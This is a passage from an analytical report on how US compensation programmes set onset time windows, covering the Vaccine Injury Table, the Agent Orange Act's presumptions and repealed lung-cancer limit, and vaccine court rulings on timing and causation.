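The evidence seems divided enough for the commission's principle to apply. The study of the 1990s seasons concerned seasonal vaccines, and the 2009 result concerned a strain that was now in every dose. There is still room for doubt, because much of the supporting evidence concerned other vaccines and no study had shown that the current seasonal vaccines cause the syndrome. The Secretary also admitted that many people would be compensated under the entry for cases that had nothing to do with a vaccine. But it would be hard on claimants to demand proof about each year's vaccine when the government did not expect to collect it.

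The upper limit of 42 days comes from the studies, which measured risk over six weeks. The Secretary did not publish the cases by day or week, so the stated reasons do not show whether the extra cases cluster in the second week or continue up to the sixth. A study that counts cases for six weeks also cannot show by itself that the risk ends then. But Salmon and colleagues found a similar excess over other time periods, which suggests that the result did not depend on the exact cut-off.

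The lower limit has a more direct biological basis. The immune reactions that produce the symptoms take at least three days, so the Secretary excluded cases that begin in the first 72 hours. A man whose legs go weak two days after a flu vaccine may well have Guillain-Barré syndrome, but on this view something other than the vaccine must have caused it.

### Shoulder injury: 48 hours

The shoulder entry covers pain and stiffness that may follow an injection into the wrong part of the upper arm. The needle or the vaccine can inflame the bursa, a fluid-filled cushion under the shoulder muscle. The injury hardly depends on what the vaccine contains, so the entry applies to nearly every vaccine injected into the muscle.

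The evidence came largely from the compensation programme itself. Its medical staff reviewed past claims and found more than 30 cases of severe, persistent shoulder pain that began shortly after a vaccination. In the series that S. Atanasoff and colleagues published in 2010, 54% of patients felt the pain immediately and 93% within 24 hours. M. Bodor and E. Montalvo had earlier described two patients whose symptoms began within 48 hours. The 2012 committee considered these reports and found convincing evidence that an injection can cause bursitis in the shoulder. The Secretary then listed a broader injury than bursitis, because some patients had related diagnoses such as tendonitis or frozen shoulder.

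The 48-hour limit is twice as long as the period in which pain began for 93% of patients in the published series. The extra 24 hours allow for people who at first mistake the injury for normal soreness. But the series was small and included only people who had filed claims. Someone whose shoulder began to hurt two weeks after a vaccination is less likely to blame the vaccine or file, so the true share of cases that begin after 24 hours may be higher than 7%. Still, a needle injury should hurt fairly soon, which makes a short window more believable than the number of patients alone would justify.

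Shoulder pain is also very common in people who have had no injection, so the Table relies heavily on its definition of the injury to exclude cases with other causes. The claimant must have had no earlier problem in that shoulder that would explain the symptoms, the pain and stiffness must be limited to the shoulder that received the injection, and there must be no other explanation. One member of the public objected that this would exclude people whose pain spread to the neck or upper back. HHS refused to widen the definition because, it said, the definition had to separate vaccine injuries from ordinary ones. Shoulder injury is still on the Table. A January 2021 rule would have removed it, but HHS (2021) moved to rescind that rule before it took effect.

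### Encephalopathy after measles vaccine: 5 to 15 days

The evidence for this entry is the weakest of the three. Natural measles can damage the brain, apparently because the virus invades nerve cells directly. The vaccine contains a weakened live measles virus, so in theory it could do the same. A delay of several days would fit that theory, since the virus would first have to multiply.

But the 2012 committee found only a few case reports and limited population data, and rated the evidence inadequate. None of the studies it examined showed that MMR vaccine causes encephalopathy or encephalitis. One of them, a comparison by Paula Ray and colleagues of children with and without encephalopathy, found no link with measles vaccination. The Secretary kept the entry anyway, citing the limited evidence and the commission's principles, and left the window at 5 to 15 days. The explanation included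 no onset times, so it doesn't show why the window should end on day 15, the limit Congress chose in 1986, rather than day 12 or day 20.

The pertussis entry has a similar history. In Britain, the National Childhood Encephalopathy Study found some evidence of acute neurological illness between one and seven days after a vaccine made from whole pertussis bacteria. American doctors have since switched to a vaccine that contains only parts of the bacteria, and no adequate study has linked the newer vaccine to encephalopathy. In the 1990s, a government vaccine committee voted to remove the injury from the Table, but the Secretary kept it, partly for policy reasons. The Table's three-day window now applies to a different vaccine from the one in the British study and is shorter than that study's seven-day period.

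A principle that favours claimants makes it easier to add an entry than to remove one. This may be fair to injured people, but it means that a window on the Table does not necessarily reflect current evidence about timing. Large studies support the six-week limit for Guillain-Barré syndrome, while the window for shoulder injury rests on a few dozen cases with recorded onset dates. The main support for the encephalopathy window is that it has been on the Table for a long time.

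One commenter argued that the new definition of encephalopathy discriminated against people whose genes or existing conditions made them more vulnerable to a vaccine. HHS replied that no sound definition could include every circumstance, and that people who didn't meet the definition could still try to prove causation.

### When a laboratory can identify the vaccine

For a few injuries, the Table lists "Not applicable" instead of a time limit. Most of these entries involve a vaccine with a weakened live virus that can itself cause disease. A laboratory can often tell whether a patient is infected with the vaccine strain or the wild virus. Finding the vaccine strain is much better evidence of the cause than the date of the first symptom, so the Table does not need a time limit as well.

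| Laboratory result | Measles disease in a person with an immune deficiency | Chickenpox illness that spreads beyond the injection area | Shingles after chickenpox vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine strain | No time limit | No time limit | No time limit |
| Wild virus or another strain | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| No test, or an unclear result | Within 12 months | 7 to 42 days | Excluded |

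Chickenpox shows that timing can be misleading. The 2012 committee looked at 550 reports of a widespread rash in people vaccinated recently or at some earlier time, where someone had tried to identify the virus. Laboratories found the wild virus in 210 cases and the vaccine strain in 125, so 63% of the cases with a clear answer were natural chickenpox. In the other 215 cases, the sample was poor or the laboratory did not find or identify a virus.

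Those 215 cases are why the Table also needs a fallback window. In the cases the committee reviewed, everyone with an apparently healthy immune system became ill within 42 days, while people with weakened immune systems became ill after anywhere from one week to 87 days. The fallback window is 42 days for everyone, and claimants do not have to show that they have an immune deficiency. Someone who became ill on day 87 would therefore qualify only with a laboratory result. The Secretary could have set a longer fallback window for people with immune deficiencies, as the Table does for polio.

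The fallback for measles is much longer and has less evidence behind it. It exists mainly because measles virus can cause a rare brain infection in people with immune deficiencies. The committee found five case reports, but two involved wild measles, and a laboratory had identified the vaccine strain in only one of the other three. Onset in the reports ranged from 8 days to 11 months, but the Table allowed only six months, so in 2017 the Secretary extended the fallback to 12 months and removed the limit for patients with a positive test.

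Shingles is the clearest case for requiring a marker. After a chickenpox infection or vaccination, the virus can lie dormant in the nerves and cause a painful rash years or decades later. Any window long enough to include late cases caused by the vaccine would also include many caused by natural chickenpox. The Table therefore sets no time limit but requires a laboratory to find the vaccine strain. The committee had 111 cases of shingles in which laboratories had found that strain, along with six in which the virus had also affected the brain or its lining. Since the filing deadline runs from the first symptom, a person who gets shingles 20 years after the vaccine can still claim. The program can thus cover a delay as long as many of RECA's without paying for shingles caused by natural chickenpox.

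The Table does not apply this logic consistently. Its definition of vaccine-strain polio infection calls for a laboratory to find poliovirus in the affected tissue and says that the laboratory should identify the vaccine strain. Yet the first symptom must still appear within 30 days, or six months for someone with an immune deficiency. If the laboratory has identified the strain, the time limit can only exclude people whose illness the vaccine probably caused. This matters little in practice, because the United States has used only inactivated polio vaccine since 2000. For polio, the Table omits the time limit only for people who catch the vaccine virus from someone else, who may have no vaccination date to count from.

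Most injuries leave no marker of this kind. Guillain-Barré syndrome looks the same after a flu vaccine as after an infection, just as Norma Jean Pollitt's tumour looked like any other breast cancer. Even where a test exists, a fallback window affects who has a reason to use it. A person whose chickenpox rash began 20 days after the vaccine already qualifies, so a test can only hurt the claim, whereas it can only help someone whose rash began after 60 days. In both cases someone has to take a sample while the virus is still present, usually before anyone has thought about compensation.

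## Listing diseases when the evidence gives no latest date: the Agent Orange Act

The Vaccine Injury Table sets a latest onset for nearly every injury. The Agent Orange list sets one for only three conditions, and a veteran with any other listed disease can qualify even if he left Vietnam more than 50 years before he fell ill. For several years the law also set a 30-year limit for lung cancer and other respiratory cancers. Congress repealed the limit in 2001, and the scientists who then looked for a better one could not find it.

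### Presuming exposure as well as causation

American forces sprayed nearly 19 million gallons of herbicide in Vietnam between 1962 and 1971 to strip away jungle cover and destroy crops. At least 11 million gallons were Agent Orange, an equal mixture of the weedkillers 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. Making 2,4,5-T also produced a contaminant, the dioxin TCDD, which accounts for most of the concern about cancer.

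At first, a sick veteran had to prove both exposure to the herbicide and that the exposure caused the illness. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Defense maintained that it could positively identify only a limited number of exposed personnel, such as the crews of the spray planes. The department did not acknowledge that ground troops had also been exposed until after a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor.

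The Act deals with contact by presuming it. Under the U.S. Code's *Presumptions of service connection*, the VA must accept that a veteran was exposed if he or she served in one of these places at the right time:

| Place | Dates |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | 9 January 1962 to 7 May 1975 |
| US or Royal Thai bases in Thailand | 9 January 1962 to 30 June 1976 |
| Laos | 1 December 1965 to 30 September 1969 |
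| Mimot or Krek in Cambodia | 16 to 30 April 1969 |
| Guam, American Samoa and their waters | 9 January 1962 to 31 July 1980 |
| Johnston Atoll | 1 January 1972 to 30 September 1977 |

In 2022, Congress added every place except Vietnam. The VA regulation *Presumptive service connection for chronic, tropical, or prisoner-of-war related disease* (Code of Federal Regulations) also covers certain units near the Korean demilitarised zone and Air Force personnel who regularly worked on former spray planes.

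Any length of service in Vietnam is enough, whereas most downwinders under RECA need a year in an affected area. The qualifying dates for Vietnam run well past the end of the spraying, so the presumption of exposure covers a soldier who first arrived in 1974. The VA can rebut it only with affirmative evidence that the veteran was not exposed.

Even when a rule is based on a whole country, people can dispute whom it covers. In 1997 the VA's lawyers decided that the presumption did not cover sailors who had stayed offshore, according to the Disabled American Veterans timeline *The 60-Year Development of the Agent Orange Presumptive*. A federal appeals court restored their coverage in January 2019, and Congress wrote it into law later that year.

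The Act's other presumption concerns causation. If a veteran with covered service develops a listed disease, the VA treats the disease as a result of that service, even if there is no military record of the disease.

### The positive association test

Congress first told the VA in 1984 to write rules on dioxin. The VA's 1985 rule presumed that everyone who served in Vietnam had been exposed but listed only one disease, chloracne, a severe skin eruption. The VA left out two other diseases because it found no "cause and effect" relationship with the herbicide. In 1989 a federal court held in *Nehmer* that this standard was too strict, because Congress had asked for a significant statistical association rather than proof of cause.

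The 1991 Act made the lower standard explicit. The VA had to list a disease if sound medical and scientific evidence showed a "positive association" between the herbicide and the disease in humans. An association counted as positive if the credible evidence for it was at least equal to the credible evidence against it.

The Act's test is easier to meet than a court's. It requires only an association, meaning that the disease is more common among exposed people, which could be because they also smoked more. Evenly balanced evidence is enough to list a disease, but not for a plaintiff to win a civil case. The test also sets no minimum for the increase in risk. Suppose an exposure raises the risk of a disease by 20%. By the formula for the probability of causation, it accounts for 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%, of the cases among exposed people. A court that relied on this figure alone would reject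 every claim, but once the VA lists the disease, all of them can succeed.

Congress also asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence regularly. For each disease, the Academy was to consider whether there was a statistical association, how much the risk increased, and whether there was a plausible biological mechanism. Its first committee, convened by the Institute of Medicine, sorted the evidence into four categories:

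- sufficient evidence of an association
- limited or suggestive evidence of an association
- inadequate or insufficient evidence to determine whether an association exists
- limited or suggestive evidence of no association

These resemble the categories in the 2012 vaccine review, but that review covered causal links. Chloracne was in the top category for Agent Orange. Respiratory cancer was only in the "limited or suggestive" category, but the VA still found a positive association. The categories grade the quality of the evidence, so there can be sufficient evidence that the risk of a disease increases slightly. They don't cover when the disease should appear, so the VA had to settle time limits separately.

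The VA's duty to list diseases under this test ended on 30 September 2015, but diseases already on the list stayed there. The PACT Act of 2022 introduced a new procedure for later decisions.

### The current list and its one-year limits

Congress put some diseases in the statute, and the VA added others by regulation:

| Latest onset | In the statute | Only in the VA's regulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Non-Hodgkin's lymphoma; Hodgkin's disease; most soft-tissue sarcomas; cancers of the lung, bronchus, larynx and trachea; multiple myeloma; bladder cancer; type 2 diabetes; parkinsonism; hypothyroidism; monoclonal gammopathy of undetermined significance (an abnormal protein in the blood); hypertension | Prostate cancer; chronic B-cell leukaemias; AL amyloidosis (a build-up of abnormal protein in the organs); Parkinson's disease; ischaemic heart disease |
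| One year | Chloracne; porphyria cutanea tarda (fragile, blistering skin) | Early-onset peripheral neuropathy (nerve damage, usually in the hands and feet) |

The one-year limit for these three conditions runs from the veteran's last day of covered service or, in the regulation's wording, last exposure. This favours the claimant, because the disease can appear later and still qualify. RECA counts its minimum delays from first exposure, which also favours the claimant because the minimum is reached sooner.

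The condition must also have become severe enough within the year to warrant a disability rating of at least 10% on the VA's scale, but the diagnosis can come later. Suppose a soldier left Vietnam on 1 June 1970, had serious blistering by April 1971 and was diagnosed with porphyria that August. He would meet the limit if medical records or witnesses showed that his symptoms had reached the 10% level by 1 June 1971.

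The science supports a short window for all three conditions. GAO's *VA Disability* (2022), from the same congressional auditor under its present name, notes that their symptoms generally appear soon after exposure, for example within weeks. GAO searched for research suggesting that symptoms could begin years later and found none.

The VA used to require that the neuropathy also clear up within two years. It dropped this condition in 2013 but kept the limit on onset (Federal Register, 2013). This was sensible, because how soon nerve damage starts is evidence of its cause, and a toxin can cause lasting damage.

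Proving an early onset is now very hard. An Institute of Medicine committee moved the three conditions to an appendix of its 2010 review because they had "little relevance for new claims" (*Short-Term Adverse Health Responses*). Yet GAO estimates that between the 2003 and 2021 fiscal years the VA decided claims for these conditions from about 130,000 Vietnam veterans and granted benefits to about 11,000, or 8%. Veterans' organisations told GAO that most claimants were unlikely to have documents from within a year of exposure. The VA therefore probably refused some veterans whose symptoms did begin in time, along with many whose nerve damage began much later and had another cause.

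The Act sets no minimum latency, so in principle a lung cancer that appeared a month after a soldier reached Vietnam would count. This hardly mattered by 1991, because the last covered service in Vietnam had ended almost 16 years earlier.

### The 30-year limit on respiratory cancers

The VA was slow to accept that the herbicides might cause lung cancer. In June 1991 the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, Edward Derwinski, found that the evidence did not establish an association. The next January the VA proposed to put lung cancer on a list of diseases not associated with dioxin, but it never finalised the proposal, according to a VA fact sheet, *What are respiratory cancers?*

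The Academy's first report, which the VA received in July 1993, changed this. On 3 February 1994, the VA announced a positive association between exposure and respiratory cancers. It also proposed to cover these cancers only if they appeared within 30 years of exposure. The VA reasoned, in a passage quoted in the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans and Agent Orange*, that respiratory cancers caused by chemicals appear within a definite period, "after which there is little effect from the exposure". Congress put the 30-year limit into the statute in November 1994, counting from the veteran's last day of service in Vietnam.

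Later reviews did not support this reasoning. The Academy's 1996 update could not estimate any latency for respiratory cancer. The 1998 update suggested that the relative risk of lung cancer might be greatest in the first decade after exposure, but concluded that nobody could set an upper limit on latency until researchers had followed some of the exposed groups for longer.

By then the limit was already excluding people. This table shows how it applied to veterans who left Vietnam at different times. The last column shows what would have happened if Congress had kept it.

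| Last day in Vietnam | Last day for the cancer to appear | Cancer appears in July 2000 | Cancer appears in July 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 1965 | 30 June 1995 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 30 June 1969 | 30 June 1999 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 30 June 1972 | 30 June 2002 | Covered | Excluded |
| 7 May 1975 | 7 May 2005 | Covered | Covered |

No new respiratory cancer in a Vietnam veteran could have met the limit after 7 May 2005. A man who left Vietnam at 20 in 1969 would have lost the presumption at 50, before the ages at which lung cancer is most common.

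The limit was also a poor match for the dates of the spraying. Spraying ended in 1971, but by the start of 2002 the window had closed for everyone who left Vietnam before 1972. It was still open only for people who were there in 1972 or later, some of whom first arrived after the spraying had ended.

In April 2001, Representative McKinney and three colleagues introduced the *Agent Orange Respiratory Cancer Act of 2001* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2001), a bill to repeal the limit. Congress repealed the limit that December as part of a larger veterans' law, and the repeal took effect on 1 January 2002.

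The law still allowed the VA to restore a limit. It required the VA to commission a study from the Academy on whether science could identify a time after which the presumption would no longer be justified. If the study contained "clear scientific evidence" for a limit, the VA had six months after receiving it to start writing one. The limit could apply only to later claims, and veterans whose cancers the VA had already accepted would keep their service connection.

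### What the 2004 study meant by latency

*Evaluation of Latent and Presumptive Periods*, the method chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2004 study, distinguishes three intervals that all end when the disease is detected. True latency starts when the disease process begins in the body, which nobody can normally observe, so most epidemiologists measure latency from first exposure. The third interval, which the committee called the presumptive period, starts when exposure ends. The VA needed to know this interval because the repealed limit ran from the veteran's departure from Vietnam.

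A man might serve in Vietnam from January 1968 to January 1969, develop a tumour in January 1985 and receive his diagnosis in January 1999. His true latency would be 14 years (tumour onset to diagnosis), his measured latency 31 years (first exposure to diagnosis), and the time since his exposure ended 30 years.

For a soldier with a short tour, latency measured from first exposure is nearly the same as time since exposure ended, but for a factory worker the two can differ by decades. A man who handled dioxin from 1950 to 1970 and developed cancer in 1985 had a measured latency of 35 years, but his exposure had ended only 15 years earlier. A drafter who took a 35-year limit from a study of such workers and applied it to time since leaving Vietnam would allow 20 years more than the evidence showed.

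The committee also explained that the VA could not rely on an average delay, because people vary in how quickly they develop cancer. To include every veteran whose cancer could be due to service, the VA would need the longest interval between the end of exposure and the disease.

The end of dioxin exposure is hard to define because the chemical collects in body fat and leaves slowly, with an average half-life of about 7.5 years. After 30 years, or four half-lives, about 6% of a dose would remain. This figure is approximate because the body removes some dioxin faster at first and the rate varies with weight and age. A soldier's contact with the spray ended when he left Vietnam, but his lungs continued to receive dioxin from his body fat for decades.

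Experiments indicate that dioxin is a tumour promoter, meaning that it helps damaged cells multiply but does not cause the original damage. If a cell in a veteran's lung was damaged in 1985, for whatever reason, the dioxin still in his body could in theory have helped it grow into a tumour. The cancer would then have started 15 years or more after he left Vietnam.

### What the studies found

The researchers compared deaths in an exposed group with the number expected at ordinary rates. A ratio of 1.0 means no excess, and 1.2 means 20% more deaths than expected. The Institute of Medicine's *Epidemiologic Studies* gives these ratios for deaths from lung or respiratory cancer in three studies of chemical workers:

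| Workers | First 10 years after first exposure | 10 to 19 years | 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Germany | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| International study, which included the other two groups | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the American study, by Fingerhut and colleagues, the excess was greatest at the end of the follow-up. It also depended on how long people had worked with dioxin. Twenty years or more after first exposure, the ratio was 1.6 for workers exposed for at least 15 years, 1.3 for those exposed for one to four years, and 1.0 (no excess) for those exposed for less than a year. None of the results was statistically significant, but a later study of the same workforce found a significant trend towards more lung cancer deaths at higher exposures.

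The result for short exposures may weaken the case for veterans with brief service, but it is based on only 17 deaths, and the committee warned against assuming that veterans would follow the same pattern over time as factory workers.

An industrial accident at Seveso, Italy, in July 1976 is in one way a closer comparison, because the release was sudden. Among men in the two most contaminated zones, there were 15 lung cancer deaths between 5 and 9 years later, compared with 9.7 expected at ordinary rates. Deaths were close to the expected number between 10 and 14 years (14 against 12.7) and higher again between 15 and 20 years (19 against 12.8). All these differences could be due to chance. Many residents of the less contaminated zone stayed there, so their contact with dioxin did not end in 1976.

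The Ranch Hand veterans, the Air Force personnel who did the spraying, had 3 respiratory cancer deaths in the first 20 years, against 5.6 expected, and 9 after that, against 7.2 expected. The numbers are small, and Michalek and colleagues did not explain whether they counted the years from first or last service, or whether that service was in Vietnam.

Crane and colleagues studied a larger set of deaths among Australian veterans of Vietnam. They recorded 210 from lung cancer, compared with 172 expected at ordinary rates. The ratio of recorded to expected deaths was 1.3 between 16 and 25 years after the start of military service, and 1.1 after that. Even if the herbicides caused the whole excess, they would account for only 18% of the lung cancer deaths.

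None of these studies measured how the risk changed after exposure ended, and most followed people for less than 30 years. So there was almost no evidence from the years in which the repealed limit would have applied. The committee used other causes of lung cancer as a guide. For example, Chinese tin miners exposed to arsenic or radon still had a raised risk more than 50 years after exposure ended. The committee concluded that the effects of dioxin could last many decades, and that it could not determine an upper limit.

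The study undermined the VA's claim that the evidence supported a definite period, but it did not show that dioxin causes cancers after 30 years. The committee did not reconsider whether the underlying association was real. With so little data, the result depended mostly on who had the burden of proof. The VA put that burden on veterans in 1994 by setting a limit without evidence of when the risk ended. The 2001 law shifted it to the VA by allowing a new limit only with clear evidence. The current statute and regulation contain no limit for respiratory cancers.

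Congress had made similar choices in 1992, when it repealed the 40-year limit for veterans exposed to radiation, and in 2000, when it repealed RECA's 30-year limit for leukaemia. There was more evidence for the leukaemia limit, because studies had shown the excess of leukaemia beginning to decline. For dioxin and lung cancer, some of the largest ratios came after 15 or 20 years. A limit might have excluded many lung cancers not caused by dioxin, but nobody could show that it would have excluded a higher proportion of those than of the cancers dioxin did cause.

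### Common diseases of age

A more general objection is that the list includes diseases that many people get as they age. The Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission raised this objection about diabetes and prostate cancer, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Some studies found slightly higher rates of these diseases among people exposed to dioxin. Nobody can tell which cases are due to dioxin, so the VA compensates all Vietnam veterans who have either disease, even if dioxin was decisive in only a small percentage of cases.

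Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of every 1,000 veterans would develop diabetes anyway, and that the herbicide raises the risk by 10%. The VA would pay for all 220 cases, although the herbicide caused only 20. If only two in every 1,000 would get a rare cancer anyway and the herbicide raised that risk by 10% too, the same proportion of cases would have occurred anyway, but the VA would pay for about a hundredth as many. Chloracne differs from both because only certain toxic chemicals cause it.

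Hypertension, or high blood pressure, is even more common and raises the same problem. Congress added it in 2022, letting surviving relatives and some veterans, including those who were terminally ill or over 85, claim immediately, and set 1 October 2026 as the date for everyone else. The statute sets no latest date of onset for hypertension, so a man who served briefly in Vietnam at 20 and developed it at 75 has the same presumption as one who developed it at 25.

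The Congressional Research Service discusses time limits as a possible remedy, because age and lifestyle may matter more as time passes after exposure. A limit would reduce the number of background cases the VA pays for. But it would raise the share of payments that go to cases the herbicide caused only if the extra risk from the herbicide falls over time relative to the ordinary risk. If the herbicide raises the risk of diabetes by 10% at every age, background cases make up the same proportion of diabetes cases at 75 as at 45.

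Listing a common disease with no latest onset date can also weaken the limits on other conditions. The VA accepts disabilities caused by another service-connected disease, and diabetes is one of the most common causes of peripheral neuropathy. A veteran whose neuropathy began in 2010 is decades too late to qualify under the early-onset entry. But if he has diabetes, which the law already presumes came from his service, he can claim that it caused the neuropathy.

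The reply to the objection is that the government was responsible for the exposure and did not record it. According to the Institute of Medicine, the obstacles to this kind of research include the lack of measurements from the time and uncertainty about which veterans encountered which substances. A soldier could not have measured dioxin in the field. It is reasonable for the government to pay some people whom the herbicide did not harm if the alternative is to refuse nearly everyone for lack of records.

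This is a strong argument for presuming exposure, but a weaker one for listing a particular disease. With perfect records, the VA could have identified the veterans who never came near the herbicide, and it might have been able to require a minimum dose. It still could not have determined which heavily exposed veterans would have developed diabetes even without exposure.

Blood tests could once have replaced some of the missing records, because dioxin stays in the body for years. Researchers measured it in some veterans' blood. At the average half-life, a soldier exposed in 1971 would still have had about 16% of the dose when Congress passed the Act in 1991. A single test would have been an imperfect guide to his past exposure, but it might have distinguished a heavily exposed veteran from one with ordinary levels. By 2026 less than 1% would remain, probably too little to distinguish most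 exposed veterans from anyone else.

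## Proving a case inside the window and outside it

A claimant whose illness or injury began outside the onset window does not always lose. Under the vaccine law, as HHS explains, a claimant can either match the Table or prove that the vaccine caused the injury. Veterans have a second way to prove a claim too, but RECA claimants do not. The three laws also differ in what the government can do about a claim that meets every condition.

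### What each side must prove

Under the U.S. Code's *Determination of eligibility and compensation*, the claimant in a vaccine case goes first and must prove each required fact by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not. In a claim for Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu vaccine, the main facts are that the person received a seasonal flu vaccine of any brand, the illness meets the Table's definition, and the first symptom appeared 3 to 42 days after the dose. According to The Vaccine Court's blog post *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (2026), the seasonal flu vaccine category already includes an mRNA vaccine that regulators approved in August 2026, although the studies behind the 42-day limit examined other vaccines.

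The special master cannot make an award on the claimant's word alone. Medical records or a medical opinion must support the claim, but no single diagnosis or test result is binding.

If the claimant proves these facts, the government can still win by proving, to the same standard, that something unrelated to the vaccine caused the injury. This could be an infection, a toxin or physical trauma, but not an unknown or hypothetical cause. The government therefore cannot defeat a claim by pointing out that doctors often don't know why people get Guillain-Barré syndrome. If the evidence for and against another cause is evenly balanced, the claimant wins.

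Ronald White lost at this stage in *White v. HHS* (2025), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for vaccine claims. White had a flu vaccine on 1 November 2017 and developed sudden weakness on 10 December, 39 days later. The special master accepted that he had made out his case. But White also had a respiratory infection, and a lung sample contained *Haemophilus influenzae*, a bacterium that does not cause flu despite its name. At least 14 of the people who treated him connected the infection with the syndrome.

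The government had to provide a medical theory of how the infection could cause the syndrome, a logical sequence of events showing that it did so in White's case, and a plausible delay between the infection and the syndrome. It also had to show that the infection was the only substantial cause. The court upheld the special master's finding that the government had met these requirements. White had reported about ten days of respiratory symptoms when the weakness began, which was a reasonable time for an immune reaction to develop.

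The special master also relied on research finding that infection generally carries a higher risk of the syndrome than vaccination does. This argument is less convincing because it applies to almost anyone who has had both. If it were enough by itself, the presumption would do little to help a claimant who had recently been ill. White's laboratory result and his doctors' opinions made the government's case much more specific.

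For some injuries, including shoulder injury, the definitions in the eCFR require the claimant to rule out other causes before the presumption applies. If the claimant cannot do so, the government has no presumption to rebut.

### When the records are missing or wrong

Suppose a woman's shoulder begins to hurt on the evening of a tetanus injection. She waits five weeks to see a doctor, who writes that the pain started two weeks before the visit. According to that record, the pain began three weeks after the injection, outside the 48-hour limit.

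The Act lets the special master find that the pain began within 48 hours even if the records omit the date or give the wrong one. The claimant must still show that this is more likely than not, because a gap in the records does not count in her favour by itself. She might have a message she sent the next morning, an account from a colleague who saw her struggling to lift her arm, or a physiotherapist's later note with the correct date.

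This rule is less useful where the Table's definition requires a particular document. For chronic arthritis after a rubella vaccine, the definition requires a medical record of the swollen joint, made within 30 days after the swelling began. A relative's testimony could help prove that the swelling started on day 20, but it apparently could not replace a missing record.

### Margaret Whitecotton's first symptom

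People who agree on the dates may still disagree about which event was the first symptom. Margaret Whitecotton was nearly four months old when she received a diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine on 18 August 1975. She had seizures that evening and the next morning. Her family sought compensation for encephalopathy, which had to begin within three days of the vaccination.

The special master accepted the seizures as symptoms of encephalopathy but rejected the claim because he judged that the encephalopathy had existed before the vaccination. His evidence was that her head had already been more than two standard deviations smaller than the average for girls her age, a condition called microcephaly. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that any symptom within the three days was enough, even if others had come earlier.

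The U.S. Supreme Court then heard the case, *Shalala v. Whitecotton* (1995), and ruled unanimously for the government. The Act requires the "first symptom or manifestation of the onset" to fall within the window. Justice Souter reasoned that the same injury cannot begin twice, so a claimant must show a symptom inside the window and no sign of the same injury before the vaccination.

Justice O'Connor added that the Federal Circuit's reading would have made another part of the Act pointless. Under that part, people who were already ill qualify only if their condition becomes significantly worse, defined as markedly greater disability, pain or illness, together with a substantial deterioration in health. No one would need to meet that test if any new symptom were enough to qualify.

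The ruling fits the wording of the Act, but it did not settle whether Margaret's encephalopathy began before the vaccine, and the Court took no view on whether her small head was evidence of the condition. The cut-off of two standard deviations below the mean is statistical, and about one girl in 44 falls below it if head sizes follow a normal curve. O'Connor noted that the family could still challenge the finding based on her head size and argue that the vaccine had made an existing condition worse.

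It also mattered that the Supreme Court considered the microcephaly as a question of onset. The Federal Circuit had held that the government could not use the microcephaly as a rival cause, because nobody knew what caused it. The Supreme Court left that point undecided, because an earlier symptom defeats a Table claim on onset before the government has to prove anything.

The three-day limit settled whether four or five days would be too long, but not when Margaret's injury began. The parties were still arguing about that in 1995, five years after her family applied. The current Table would settle part of this dispute, because under it seizures alone do not count as the first symptom of encephalopathy. Margaret would need other evidence of an acute brain injury.

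### Proving causation without the Table

Margaret Althen was 49 when she received tetanus and hepatitis A vaccines on 28 March 1997. Eighteen days later she sought treatment for a constant headache and blurred vision, and within four more days she had lost the sight in her right eye. She had a disorder that damages the insulating layer around nerve fibres. The Table did not list this disorder for tetanus vaccine, so she had to prove causation.

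The special master rejected her claim because she had no peer-reviewed research linking the vaccine to her injury. In the Federal Circuit's *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), the judges decided that he had demanded too much, since the Act accepts medical opinion as evidence. They required three things from an Off-Table claimant:

- a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury
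- a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for the injury
- a "proximate temporal relationship" between them, meaning a delay that makes medical sense

The first two requirements roughly correspond to general and specific causation. Althen met all three through her expert's testimony, even though medical researchers had not established that tetanus vaccine could cause such an injury. The court explained that Congress wanted close cases decided in favor of injured claimants.

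The third requirement, like the Table, concerns timing, but it doesn't specify a number of days. The Table sets an acceptable delay for everyone with a listed injury, whereas an Off-Table claimant needs an expert to propose and defend one.

Richelle Pafford's experts could not do this. She developed a fever and neck pain 11 days after several childhood vaccinations in March 1998, and a doctor later diagnosed Still's disease, a form of childhood arthritis. The special master accepted that vaccines could cause it. But one expert gave no time frame, and the other gave one only for joint conditions in general. Richelle had also had a cold, tonsillitis and a bacterial infection around the same time.

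She lost at the Federal Circuit in *Pafford v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2006) because her experts had not shown what the normal delay was. The court did not find that 11 days was too short or too long.

This is hard to reconcile with *Althen*, which was meant to help people whose injuries medicine does not fully understand. For a rare disease, the usual delay before onset may be unknown. Judge Dyk dissented, objecting to what he called unwarranted bright-line tests for causation. But the majority had a legitimate concern that, without some limit on timing, a claimant could blame a vaccine for an illness that began years later, simply because the vaccine came first.

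### Guillain-Barré syndrome on day 41 and day 45

Suppose a man gets a flu vaccine on 1 October and then, like White, catches a chest infection and develops Guillain-Barré syndrome. The experts disagree about the cause, and the special master finds the evidence evenly balanced between the vaccine and the infection.

| | First symptom on 11 November (day 41) | First symptom on 15 November (day 45) |
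|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the cause | The government | The claimant |
| Evidence about the delay | He only has to prove the date | His expert must also defend a 45-day delay |
| The chest infection | The government must prove it was the only substantial cause | It can defeat the claim by leaving the cause in doubt |
| Evidence evenly balanced | He wins | He loses |

The last row is compatible with the principle that close calls go to claimants, because an Off-Table claimant still has to show that causation is more likely than not, and an even balance falls just short of that. In *Pafford*, the special master considered the other illnesses just as likely to have triggered the disease, and the claimant lost.

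Without the infection, the man would have a better chance on day 45. His expert could argue that the 42-day limit reflects how long the studies counted cases, and that an immune reaction is unlikely to stop abruptly after six weeks. The government's expert could reply that those studies don't show any extra cases in the seventh week, and that people also get the syndrome without being vaccinated. Either argument could persuade a special master.

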